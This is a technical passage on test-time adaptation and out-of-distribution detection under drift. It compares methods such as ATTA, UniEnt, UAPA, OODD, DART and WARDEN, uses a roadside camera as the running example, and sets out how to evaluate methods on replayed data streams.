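*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) addresses segmentation, where the network classifies every pixel. This helps distinguish drift from unknown objects, since snow changes the whole scene and a deer changes only part of it.

ATTA first asks whether the scene has shifted. In each batch-normalisation layer $l$, it compares the image's own statistics with the stored ones, and turns the total difference into a probability:

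$$P_{\text{shift}} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{a + \sum_l D\big(N(\mu_l,\sigma_l)\,\|\,N(\mu_l^{\text{stored}},\sigma_l^{\text{stored}})\big)}{b}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $a$ and $b$ come from the variation in the training data. The network then blends the two sets of statistics. If $P_{\text{shift}} = 0.8$, a stored mean of 2 and an image mean of 4 give a blended mean of 3.6.

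ATTA's second stage fits two normal distributions to the pixels' OOD scores and treats pixels in the higher-scoring group as unknown. It then trains the final classification block on the pixels it can classify with some certainty, with "unknown" as an extra class. Unknown pixels get more weight because there are few of them. ATTA restores the original weights before the next image, so errors can't build up from one image to the next.

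Gao and colleagues tested it with PEBAL, an existing detector, on city scenes with pasted-in objects. They also added smog, colour changes and blur. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are really unknown, summarised over all thresholds.

| Method | AUROC, clean | AUROC, shifted | Average precision, clean | Average precision, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, frozen | 99.6 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 57.0 |
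| Batch statistics | 99.3 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.0 |
| Tent | 99.0 | 98.9 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| ATTA | 99.7 | 99.2 | 93.6 | 87.1 |

Batch statistics and Tent improved detection greatly on shifted scenes but worsened it on clean ones. ATTA avoided that harm. Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the same shifted scenes, so a separate set of 60 real road photographs is a fairer test. Average precision on those photographs rose from 45.1% to 55.8% with the first stage alone and to 59.1% with both, so most of the gain came from the first stage, which judges the scene.

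The method could still fail on the road if a herd fills the frame, because the herd would look like a shifted scene. It could also fail on an image with no unknown object, because the second stage always fits two groups and the higher group may be just the snowiest pixels.

### Recent open-set methods

Later work has mostly refined UniEnt's method. AEO, a 2025 method for video with sound, uses a fixed entropy threshold as its filter. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which moved an action classifier from cartoons to people, AEO raised accuracy from 61.4% to 64.2% and AUROC from 67.7% to 79.4%.

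Zhao and colleagues' own method, ROSETTA, replaces entropy raising with two other terms. One turns the features of suspected ID images towards their class average, which raises confidence without making the features longer. The other shortens the features of suspected OOD images. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the second term raised AUROC from 85.6% to 93.8% but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%, a smaller trade-off than before.

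UAPA, from Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, improves the filter. It combines two scores:

$$S = \lambda\,S_{\text{proto}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{unc}}$$

$S_{\text{proto}}$ is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the image's features in a frozen copy of the network and any class's weight vector. $S_{\text{unc}}$ comes from the adapting network and is high when its logits are small. UAPA rescales $S_{\text{unc}}$ to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, so in a batch of only vehicles, the least certain vehicle still gets a score of 1.

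Hu and colleagues ran these methods without resets, with half of every batch OOD. The table gives ID accuracy and AUROC in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | AUROC | Tiny-ImageNet-C, accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 81.7 | 77.9 | 53.3 | 60.6 | 22.4 | 48.1 |
| Batch statistics | 84.2 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 33.8 | 56.4 |
| Tent | 79.1 | 67.8 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 52.2 |
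| OSTTA | 84.2 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 75.1 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.2 | 59.0 | 88.1 | 34.5 | 61.8 |
| ROSETTA | 84.9 | 85.1 | 59.5 | 87.0 | 34.1 | 65.6 |
| UAPA | 84.5 | 96.2 | 60.1 | 93.3 | 33.9 | 67.5 |

UAPA has the best AUROC throughout, but I wouldn't treat the ranking as settled. ROSETTA's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C is 85.1% here and 93.8% in Zhao and colleagues' paper. The version of ROSETTA built on EATA instead of Tent reached an AUROC of 97.5% and an accuracy of 85.4% in that paper, both higher than UAPA's. Hu and colleagues also used only one random seed.

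The choice of network may matter as much as the method. In Li and Shelhamer's tests on ImageNet-C with 50% OOD images, UniEnt on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 50.1%, no better than chance. SAR on a vision transformer had an AUROC of 68.5% and much higher accuracy, although SAR's filter isn't meant for unknown classes. Li and Shelhamer don't report results for the frozen transformer, so some or all of that advantage may have been there before adaptation.

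### The filter depends on the weakened detector

All of these filters have to recognise OOD inputs, which drift makes harder. Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to find the best possible entropy threshold, but it correctly sorted only 76% of CIFAR-10-C inputs and 60% of Tiny-ImageNet-C inputs. Many of the errors were badly corrupted ID images misclassified as OOD.

UniEnt's loss reinforces such errors. With a 70% confidence cut-off, a snowy lorry at 68% counts as OOD, and one step lowers its confidence to 64%. A deer at 72% counts as ID, and its confidence rises to 76%. The network therefore learns to be unsure about the lorries that most need adaptation, much as WOODS learned to reject shifted ID images.

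Trying to detect unknown classes can lower accuracy even when the stream contains none. On CIFAR-10-C without OOD images, Li and Shelhamer measured an accuracy of 83.8% for UniEnt and 87.9% for Tent.

The problem is worse when OOD inputs are rare. In the filter test above, UniEnt's accuracy fell from 84.6% before filtering to 68.5% after, so it rejected at least 16% of ID images. If the same rates held for a camera with 1,200 images a day, 12 of them animals and the rest vehicles, the filter would reject about 9 animals and 190 vehicles, so over 95% of the images used to raise entropy would be vehicles. Hu and colleagues varied the OOD share from 10% to 90%, and UAPA gave the best combined results across that range, but they did not test a share as low as the 1% in this example.

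OOD inputs that resemble known classes do less damage to the classifier than dissimilar ones, but they are much harder to detect. Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.2% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs, and 85.3% when they were house numbers. When Hu and colleagues split the CIFAR classes themselves into known and unknown, UAPA's AUROC was 64.3%, and using batch statistics alone gave 62.1%. A camera that has to tell sledges from bicycles would be closer to this case than to the house numbers.

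### A separate copy for detection

An operator can also use one network that adapts and classifies the vehicles, and a frozen copy that computes the OOD score. Updates then can't lower a deer's score, and the reference memory stays valid because the features it stores don't change.

In Li and Shelhamer's first test, classifying with Tent's adapted network and detecting OOD inputs with the frozen one would have kept Tent's accuracy at 85.3% and raised AUROC from 70.0% to 77.9%. We can infer this because accuracy depends only on the first network and AUROC only on the second. The improvement would have required a second forward pass. UniEnt's AUROC of 87.2% is still higher, so separating the two tasks gives up the gains that adapting the detector can bring when OOD inputs are plentiful and easy to recognise.

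Drift in the images can still harm a frozen copy, whose AUROC on ImageNet-C was 43.5%, worse than guessing. One compromise is to have the copy use current batch statistics without taking gradient steps. This gave a higher AUROC than the frozen baseline in all three of Hu and colleagues' tests. However, bursts of deer can still distort those statistics, and ATTA's results on clean scenes show that using new statistics can hurt performance when nothing has shifted.

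The frozen copy's scores could also determine which images the classifier learns from. Some selections would be wrong, but the updates wouldn't compound the errors, because learning from one deer wouldn't change how the frozen copy scores the next. UAPA does this in part, and removing its frozen score lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10-C from 96.2% to 85.4% and accuracy from 84.5% to 78.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, AUROC fell by only 3 points. Hu and colleagues didn't test fully separating selection from the updates, so these results are encouraging but indirect evidence.

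The classifier's answer is used only if the detector accepts the input. If the frozen copy is the detector and it flags every snowy lorry, the adapted classifier's ability to name them doesn't help. The operator has to keep resetting the frozen copy's threshold with confirmed winter vehicles, and if their scores have moved into the deer's range, no threshold will fully separate the two.

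## Updating the detector's reference memory

When a frozen detector compares January images with features stored in summer, drift can make it rank known objects as more unusual than unknown ones. An operator can update the stored features without changing the classifier's weights. This keeps the class predictions the same, and the operator can undo a bad update by restoring the old memory. Deciding what to store is hard because, without labels, the detector has to rely on its own scores.

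### OODD: a dictionary of suspected unknowns

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from AUTO, keeps two sets of features, called dictionaries. The ID dictionary comes from training images and never changes. The OOD dictionary collects suspected unknowns from the stream.

1. Before deployment, take several random crops of each training image and keep the one that the classifier is most confident about. Store the features of the most confident half of these crops in each class.
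2. For a new input, find the cosine similarity to its $K$-th most similar entry in the ID dictionary. A low value is suspicious.
3. If the OOD dictionary has room, add the input's features. If it is full, add them only if the input is more suspicious than the least suspicious entry, and drop that entry.
4. Compute the OOD score from both dictionaries:

$$S(x) = \cos_{(5)}^{\text{OOD}}(x) - \cos_{(K)}^{\text{ID}}(x)$$

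The first term is the fifth-highest similarity to any entry in the OOD dictionary. Suppose a deer has similarities of 0.40 (OOD) and 0.60 (ID), so its score is −0.20, while a snowy lorry has 0.30 and 0.70 and scores −0.40. Once several deer are in the OOD dictionary, the next deer's OOD similarity might rise to 0.85, which lifts its score to 0.25. If snowy lorries are added instead, the same rise to 0.85 gives the next lorry a score of 0.15, above the deer's −0.20. One wrong entry does little harm because the score uses the fifth-highest similarity, but a lorry stuck in front of the lens could add five near copies within seconds.

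Yang and colleagues fill the OOD dictionary with low-confidence crops of training images to avoid erratic scores at the start. They also keep a few such crops permanently.

On CIFAR-100, OODD lowered FPR95 from 53.65% for nearest neighbours to 24.74% when the OOD images were clearly different from the known classes, such as digits and textures. When the OOD images resembled the known classes, FPR95 fell only from 61.22% to 56.98%, and on the full ImageNet it rose slightly, from 70.87% to 71.41%. The OOD dictionary accounts for most of the gain. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with clearly different OOD images, adding the dictionary alone cut FPR95 from 30.35% to 21.47%, and the other parts of the method lowered FPR95 to 20.89%.

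Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when the OOD inputs change. They kept CIFAR-100 as the ID data and presented textures, photographs of places and house numbers one after another, in three orders. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Order | Textures | Places | House numbers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, places, house numbers | 35.33 | 53.61 | 18.68 | 35.87 |
| Places, house numbers, textures | 45.42 | 50.60 | 17.76 | 37.93 |
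| House numbers, textures, places | 42.40 | 58.63 | 8.12 | 36.39 |
| Without OODD | 53.56 | 60.70 | 51.75 | 55.34 |

OODD helped wherever an OOD set came in the sequence, but each set had its best result when it came first and its worst when it came last. This is probably because dictionary entries never expire. A texture image stays in the dictionary until images that look more OOD replace it, which leaves less room for images of house numbers that arrive later.

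The ID images didn't drift in this test. On the road, images of lorries in snow could enter the OOD dictionary in December and stay there until spring, raising the score of every later image of a snowy lorry. The admission rule wouldn't correct this, because it always compares new images with the summer features.

Vehicles also enter the dictionary without drift if OOD inputs are rare. In the earlier example, ID scores come from N(0,1) and OOD scores from N(3,1). If a camera records 1,200 images a day and 1% of them are animals, only 120 animals pass in ten days, so vehicles would fill about four-fifths of a 512-entry dictionary. After 100 days, they would fill about 11%. Yang and colleagues observed the same effect when they enlarged the dictionary, as more ID images accumulated in it and detection got worse.

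One test used about 1% OOD inputs, mixing 100 of them at random into 10,000 ID images. AUROC fluctuated more over the first few batches when the dictionary started empty, then settled at similar values however it was initialized. But the test compared starting points, so it doesn't show how much the dictionary helps when OOD inputs are that rare.

### DART: following two averages

DART, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, stores far less, keeping only one ID prototype and one OOD prototype for each of several layers. These prototypes are estimates of the average ID and OOD features, made without labels. The paper found that the line between the two averages still separates ID from OOD features on corrupted images.

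1. In the first batch, split the images into a confident and an unconfident group by their softmax confidence. The average features of the two groups are the first prototypes, $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$.
2. In each later batch, score every image by its relative distance from the prototypes, where $z$ is its feature vector:

$$S(x) = \frac{\lVert z - p_{\text{ID}}\rVert}{\lVert z - p_{\text{ID}}\rVert + \lVert z - p_{\text{OOD}}\rVert}$$

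3. Split the batch into two groups with Otsu's method, which tries every cut-off and picks the one that makes the variance between the groups largest.
4. Discard images unusually far from the prototype of their group, and average the features of the rest.
5. Move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
6. In every tenth batch, check whether the prototypes have swapped places. The reference is the average of the images with high softmax confidence. If the ID prototype is more than twice as far from it as the OOD prototype, and also has the lower cosine similarity, exchange the two.

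The final OOD score is the average of the scores from each layer. Averaging helps because corruptions affect layers differently. Noise mostly reduced separation in the later layers, while some kinds of blur reduced it more in the early ones.

A vehicle at distance 3 from the ID prototype and 6 from the OOD prototype scores 0.33. A deer at distances 6 and 4 scores 0.60. If snow shifts all the features in the same direction, these distances change at first but return to their old values as the prototypes follow. The prototypes have covered 89% of the shift after ten batches, which takes the road camera less than two days with batches of 200.

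The main tests applied the same corruption to ID and OOD images. The table compares DART with OODD and with ODIN, a frozen score based on softmax confidence after a small change to the image. Values are percentages, averaged over five OOD datasets and 15 corruptions.

| Method | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 59.31 | 80.01 | 85.09 | 64.54 |
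| OODD | 67.63 | 73.71 | 54.43 | 83.56 |
| DART | 19.16 | 89.05 | 52.73 | 77.69 |

On ImageNet, DART's FPR95 was 40 points lower than ODIN's, which was the second best. On CIFAR-100, DART's FPR95 was slightly lower than OODD's, but OODD ranked the images better overall. In an ImageNet test, DART needed 0.04 MB of memory, compared with 5.3 GB for OODD.

DART did much worse on one of the five OOD sets than its ImageNet average suggests. Its FPR95 was 68.87% on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects chosen to be difficult, and below 9% on the other four. A single OOD prototype also works badly when the unknowns have little in common, possibly because their average may not be close to any of them. Mixing two OOD sources did little harm, but AUROC fell to 68.08% when the researchers mixed all five.

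### When the prototypes swap

DART can fail completely if it swaps its two prototypes, because this reverses every score. The error persists across batches, since images near the wrong prototype go into that prototype's next average. Checking for swaps raised average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 74.33% to 77.69%, and the plots for individual corruptions show sudden jumps where the check corrected a swap.

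Some reversals probably remain in the main results. With photographs of plants and animals as OOD inputs on corrupted ImageNet, FPR95 was only 7.60%, but AUROC was 93.18%, nearly 7 points below a perfect score. Such a large loss when so few OOD images were accepted as ID suggests that those images ranked as more familiar than almost all the ID images, as they would in batches with reversed prototypes.

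The check relies on softmax confidence, so it fails when the classifier assigns lower confidence to known objects than to unknown ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports a test with the strongest corruption on the ID images and a milder one on the OOD images, in which AUROC fell below 0.4%. The researchers consider such a mismatch unlikely when all objects share the same surroundings. On a road at night, however, a fast car could be badly blurred while a deer standing still is sharp.

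### DART when OOD inputs are rare

Every batch in DART's main tests contained 100 ID and 100 OOD images, an even split that suits Otsu's method very well. If scores again follow N(0,1) and N(3,1), the method sets the threshold at 1.5 and puts 93% of each group on the correct side. With 198 vehicles and 2 deer, it sets the threshold near the middle of the vehicles' scores, so about 94 vehicles and both deer are used to update the OOD prototype.

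The researchers varied the share of OOD data with a ResNet-50, using ImageNet as ID data and plants and animals as OOD data. They also tried a more careful version that starts with five balanced batches and then moves the prototypes only a twentieth of the way each time.

| OOD share of each batch | FPR95, standard | AUROC, standard | FPR95, careful start | AUROC, careful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
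| 50% | 14.29 | 96.46 | – | – |
| 20% | 23.02 | 93.88 | – | – |
| 10% | 68.57 | 70.31 | 14.00 | 96.21 |
| 5% | – | – | 16.96 | 95.34 |
| 1% | – | – | 30.18 | 89.20 |

The standard version worked well down to an OOD share of 20% but not at 10%. With the careful start, DART was still useful at 1%. But the careful start uses five balanced batches of 200 images, which contain 500 OOD images, and a camera that records 12 animals a day would take six weeks to collect that many. Someone would also have to pick them out to balance the batches, so in practice this version needs labels at the start. Slower updates also delay the response to snow, because the prototypes need about 45 batches, or more than a week, to cover 90% of a shift.

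Every batch in these tests had the same share of OOD samples, but a real road can go for days without an animal. Otsu's method splits a batch in two even if it contains no animals, and the standard version then moves the OOD prototype towards half of the vehicles. After ten such batches, only 11% of the prototype comes from earlier data.

DART's reported AUROC and FPR95 are also averages of per-batch values. They would stay the same if all scores rose from one batch to the next, so they don't test whether a fixed threshold would keep working. The researchers did pool scores over the whole stream when they ran DART on one image at a time, after a balanced start with 200 images. With places as OOD inputs, AUROC was 76.12%, compared with 96.31% for batches. Part of that gap may come from pooling and part from noisier updates.

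### A model of self-poisoning

If a memory influences which inputs it admits, one mistake makes similar mistakes more likely. Balachandran models this loop in the unreviewed preprint discussed earlier. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong entries in the memory, which for an OOD dictionary means ID inputs. Suppose the chance that the next admission is wrong is

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

where $a$ is the chance with a clean memory and $b$ measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. The share of wrong entries rises when $q(\rho) > \rho$ and falls when $q(\rho) < \rho$. It therefore settles where the two are equal:

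$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

This holds if $b$ is below 1 and the result is below 1. Otherwise the memory eventually contains only wrong entries.

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$, the memory settles at 10% wrong entries. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.95$, it settles at 20%, even though the detector makes a fifth as many mistakes when its memory is clean. The second memory also deteriorates more slowly, so a short trial can make it look better than the first. Suppose both memories hold 1,000 entries and replace 20 random ones after each batch. After 100 batches, the first has 6.3% wrong entries and the second has 1.9%. After 1,000 batches, they have 10% and 12.6%, and the second is still getting worse.

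Balachandran measured $a$ and $b$ for an OOD dictionary that adds a fixed share of every batch, choosing the inputs it scores as most OOD. The last column gives the formula's result for his values.

| OOD share of the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Wrong entries in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

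At a 1% OOD share, feedback hardly matters. Even with a clean dictionary, 94% of admissions are wrong, and feedback raises this only to 97%. The main problem is the fixed quota. If a rule admits 10% of every batch when only 1% is OOD, at least 90% of the inputs it admits must be ID, even if it ranks them perfectly. Feedback matters more at OOD shares of 5% and 10%, where it raises the share of wrong admissions by 37 and 57 percentage points.

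The preprint puts more weight on a fit that pools all these streams, with $a \approx 0.05$ and $b \approx 0.95$. For three of the four network types, the pooled values give a long-run share of about 85% to 87%, although the preprint describes the result as complete poisoning in every setting. When $b is this close to 1, small errors in $a$ or $b$ change the share a lot, so the formula is more useful for explaining the loop than for predicting the exact share.

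### Losses with rare outliers in bursts

When OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, this dictionary lowered AUROC by 16.3 points on average compared with the same detector left frozen. In a repeat with new random seeds, it lowered AUROC by 11.4 points. More than 90% of the dictionary's entries were ID inputs. With 1% OOD inputs in bursts, the dictionary lowered AUROC in all 96 combinations of network and data, by up to 41 points.

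The detector's false alarm rate fell towards zero at the same time, because it flagged almost nothing. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the detector was working unusually well.

A smaller quota reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In 12 of the settings, with 1% or 5% OOD inputs, the average loss was 8.2 points when the dictionary admitted 5% of each batch and 36.7 points when it admitted half. A memory that collects the most familiar-looking inputs as new ID examples lost much less, 2.6 points in the main test. When ID inputs make up at least 90% of the stream, most of the inputs it admits are bound to be ID.

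### Admission against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, is to keep the memory out of its own admission decisions. It judges each candidate with a frozen score against a frozen reserve of ID inputs:

1. Compute the input's conformal p-value $p$ from the reserve scores, as in CDC.
2. Turn it into a measure of evidence, $e = 0.1\,p^{-0.9}$, which is large for extreme inputs.
3. In a batch of 64, sort these values and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th highest is at least $640/k$. Admit those $k$ inputs, or none if no $k$ qualifies.

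The third step limits the expected share of wrong admissions in each batch to 10%. It also requires every admitted input to have $e \ge 10$, or a p-value of at most 0.006. Mistakes already in the memory can't loosen this requirement, which removes the loop. With a reserve of 1,500 inputs, the expected number of ID inputs admitted per batch is at most about 0.6, with 95% confidence. An attacker who chooses the OOD inputs can't raise this limit, as long as the ID inputs still resemble the reserve. Within the limit, though, extreme OOD inputs can make it easier for ID inputs to be admitted, because a larger $k$ lowers the threshold of $640/k$.

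With a reserve of 1,500 inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1501, which gives $e \approx 72$. The rule therefore admits nothing unless at least nine inputs in the batch qualify together, so a lone deer could never enter the memory, though a herd could.

In the standard runs, the share of ID inputs in WARDEN's dictionary never exceeded 11.1%, and the false alarm rate averaged 5.6%, against a target of 10%. But Balachandran acknowledges that this clean memory didn't improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs with the frozen score, so its AUROC is identical to the frozen detector's. It can flag an input for either its frozen score or its similarity to the dictionary, and each test gets half of the false alarm target. Adding the dictionary test raised the average share of OOD inputs caught only from 62.3% to 62.6%. Dropping that test and using the whole target for the frozen score caught a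 median of 11 percentage points more of the OOD inputs than WARDEN did.

The guarantee also requires a reserve that matches current ID inputs, and the experiments used one from the test period. If the reserve came from summer and heavy snow raised vehicle scores by 2.5 standard deviations, the rule would admit about a third of the vehicles as OOD. Freezing the reserve stops mistakes from compounding, but drift can still cause them. The operator has to replace the reserve with confirmed winter vehicles, just as when resetting a threshold.

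### Why some memories gained and others lost

DART's gains and the preprint's losses come from very different streams. Half of each batch was OOD in DART's main tests, while the preprint's large losses occurred when at most 10% of inputs were OOD and these arrived in bursts. With Balachandran's measurements, the formula predicts that the same admission rule leaves 97% wrong entries at a 1% OOD share and 20% at a 50% share. DART's AUROC fits this pattern, falling from 96.46% to 70.31% when the OOD share went from 50% to 10%.

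The preprint's results don't apply directly to OODD, although Balachandran calls his dictionary "OODD-style". OODD admits inputs by comparing them with the fixed ID dictionary and has no quota per batch, so once its own dictionary is full, a batch of ordinary vehicles may add nothing. OODD therefore already avoids the feedback that WARDEN removes, but it can still collect ID inputs when OOD inputs are rare or the ID data drift. None of the three papers reports how OODD itself compares with a frozen detector when 1% of inputs are OOD and arrive in bursts.

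The features were also scaled differently. Balachandran rescaled his features to have roughly equal variance in every direction and little correlation, and found that even a clean OOD dictionary made the ranking worse. Yang and colleagues only scaled each feature vector to length one, and their dictionary helped. A dictionary may improve a nearest-neighbour score less when the features are better scaled, but no experiment here compares the two treatments directly.

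The preprint's streams are the closer match for the road camera, where perhaps 1% of images show animals, with long gaps between them. Reviewers already look at the flagged images, so the operator could add only the deer they confirm to the OOD dictionary. This avoids guessing and keeps vehicles out, but makes for a slower start. The dictionary would still lack the kinds of animals that the detector misses, unless audits of accepted images find them. Each update to the memory changes the scores, so the operator has to reset the threshold afterwards, as with Tent.

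### New normal behaviour in time series

The same loop occurs in monitoring systems that learn normal behaviour from sensor readings. *When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim, Park and Choo, 2024) adapts a network that reconstructs a window of readings and flags the time steps it reconstructs badly. The method updates the network's weights, but it selects the data for these updates in much the same way that a memory-based detector selects what to store.

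The method first estimates the current trend with an exponential average of the window means. It subtracts this trend from the readings before passing them to the network, then adds the trend back to the network's output. After each window, the network trains only on the time steps it has just classified as normal.

Training only on accepted steps keeps out obvious faults, but it can also prevent the system from adapting to new conditions. If a factory changes its production schedule and every reading exceeds the threshold, the network gets no new training data and keeps raising alarms. Kim and colleagues therefore use all the readings, including flagged ones, to estimate the trend.

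This creates the opposite risk, that the system learns a fault as normal. Suppose a pressure sensor normally reads 10, jumps to 14 and stays there. The system raises an alarm when a reading is more than 2 away from the trend, a running average in which the latest window has a weight of 10%. In the seventh window the trend reaches 12.1, so the alarm stops and the network starts to learn the new readings as normal, whether an engineer changed the setting or a valve is stuck.

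On data from a water treatment testbed, adaptation raised a simple network's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.892 and its F1 score from 0.765 to 0.784. It helped little on credit card transactions, which had hardly drifted. Kim and colleagues chose several of the other datasets because they had drifted strongly, so the average gain is weak evidence of how much adaptation would help on a typical sensor.

The F1 scores are also hard to reproduce in live use, because the thresholds were chosen using test data. For one rival detector on a second water system, the best threshold was 585.8, but the highest score in its training data was 0.225, so no operator could have chosen that threshold in advance. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show whether an alarm stopped because the fault ended or because the detector adapted to it. The plant's maintenance log may be the quickest way to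 find out.

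## Testing on a replayed stream and choosing a method

Many of the failures described so far did not appear in short or balanced tests. Tent was stable for 256 batches but collapsed on longer streams, and DART worked well until OOD inputs became rare. An operator can check for such failures before deployment by replaying recorded images to each candidate method in the order they arrived.

### The replay

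1. Divide the recording by date. For the road camera, train on the first summer, choose settings on the first winter, and keep the second winter for the final test.
2. Start the frozen baseline and every candidate with the same network, threshold and reference memory.
3. For each batch, store the scores, classes and decisions before the method updates anything.
4. Let the method update. Give it a label only if a reviewer would have supplied one, and only after the usual delay.
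5. After each window, such as a week, run a fixed set of labelled images (the *probe set*) through a saved copy of each system, so that these images can't influence the adaptation.
6. Repeat with other random seeds and other versions of the stream.

A useful second baseline is a frozen network whose threshold the operator resets with the same labels the candidate receives. Without it, gains from resetting the threshold can look like gains from adaptation.

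Step 3 tests a model on the next period's data before training on them, as *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) recommends. In all 18 combinations of network and training method that the paper tested, accuracy was 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on new images from the training period than on images from the next period.

The order of the images can change which method performs best. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, compared a frozen model with four adaptation methods on the same images in two orders, one random and one with related images grouped together. The best choice changed between orders in 157 of 270 comparisons on CIFAR-100-C, and in 33 of 36 on a set of photographs and drawings. An operator who shuffles the stream before replaying it could therefore choose the wrong method.

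The operator should then vary the stream:

- OOD share: 0.1%, 1% and 10%.
- Arrival of OOD inputs: spread out, or in bursts of 50.
- Batch size: 16, 64 and 200.
- Speed of drift: as recorded, four times as fast (by keeping every fourth image), and abrupt (by cutting from November straight to January).

Testing every combination of conditions would take 54 runs per method, while starting from the most likely conditions and changing one at a time takes eight. The operator should add a run in which OOD inputs are rare and arrive in bursts, since that combination did the most damage to reference memories.

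Testing at a low OOD share requires a long stream. At a share of 0.1%, a month of 36,000 images contains only 36 OOD images, too few for a precise estimate of the miss rate. Inserting the same few deer images repeatedly doesn't help, because a detector with a memory would recognise the repeats.

### Tuning on earlier data

Adaptation methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that strongly affect their results. If researchers try many settings and report the one with the best test accuracy, they use labels that an operator wouldn't have.

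Part of the resulting advantage is luck. Suppose eight settings are equally good, and their measured accuracies vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring setting will look 1.4 points better than it is, on average. With 16 settings, it will look 1.8 points better. The frozen baseline has no such settings to choose from, so selection doesn't inflate its measured accuracy.

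The larger part comes from real differences between settings, which the operator can't measure without labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) tried eight settings for Tent and 16 for EATA, and compared ways of choosing among them. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C, where the frozen baseline reached 17.97%.

| How they chose the setting | Tent | EATA |
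|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy with all test labels | 31.37 | 35.98 |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.29 | 32.25 |
| Best accuracy on the original, clean data | 27.98 | 28.87 |
| Best accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.08 | 14.60 |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 1.52 | 1.96 |

EATA beat Tent by 4.6 points when settings were chosen using all the test labels. When settings were chosen on CIFAR-100-C, EATA was 16.5 points worse than Tent and worse than the frozen baseline. Choosing settings by entropy worked very badly for both methods, because a collapsed network can make very confident predictions. Choosing them with a hundred labels usually came within one point of the best setting, although EATA lost 3.7 points in this comparison.

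*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends an approach similar to the one in the CIFAR-100-C row, choosing settings on a held-out group of corruptions and then testing on different datasets. This prevents leakage, but EATA's result shows that good settings may not transfer. For a road camera, labelled images from an earlier winter on the same road should be a better guide.

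The tuning stream should be about as long as the method will run between resets. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.68% accuracy with settings chosen on another dataset and 60.36% with the best setting. On a single pass, the gap was less than one percentage point.

### What to report for each window

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of ID inputs flagged at the threshold in use at that moment |
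| Miss rate | Share of OOD inputs accepted at the same threshold |
| AUROC | Ranking of OOD above ID inputs within the window |
| ID accuracy | Share of ID inputs named correctly, both before the detector acts and after it has removed the flagged ones |
| Decision churn | Share of the probe set whose class or flag has changed since the previous window, with harmful changes listed separately |
| Worst window | Highest false alarm rate or miss rate, or lowest accuracy, in any window |
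| Recovery time | Time from a change until a measure is back within a chosen margin of its target and stays there |

FPR95 can't replace the first two rows.

The average false alarm rate can look acceptable even when the rate in one week is too high. This invented example gives false alarm rates, in percent, for three systems with the same miss rate. The target is 5%, and snow begins in week 3.

| System | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Average | Worst |
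|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 5 | 6 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 26 |
| Method A | 4 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| Method B | 6 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Method A has the better average and recovers in one week, while method B takes three. But with 8,400 vehicles a week, A produces 2,520 false alarms in week 3 and B produces 1,176. If reviewers can check 1,500 images a week, only B is usable.

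The same reversal occurs in real results. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested methods on later Yearbook portraits. Averaging network weights during training gave the best average accuracy, 84.25%, with 67.90% in the worst year. Fine-tuning on each year in turn had a lower average, 81.98%, but a higher worst-year accuracy, 69.62%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 6 points for ordinary training. Iovine and colleagues also found a reversal on Yearbook, between two methods that protect important weights. One averaged 92.6% with a minimum of 70.3%, and the other averaged 90.9% with a minimum of 73.3%.

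The result in the worst window also depends on chance. With 200 labelled vehicles a week and a constant false alarm rate of 5%, the worst of 52 weeks would typically show about 9%. A bad window is therefore a reason to label more data before blaming the method.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, use *net batch harm*, a measure in which gains in one batch don't offset losses in another. For each batch, they count how many more mistakes the adapted model makes than the frozen one and treat negative numbers as zero. They then add up the counts and divide by the number of test images. If adaptation prevents ten mistakes in one batch of 100 images and adds ten in the next, average accuracy is unchanged but net batch harm is 5%.

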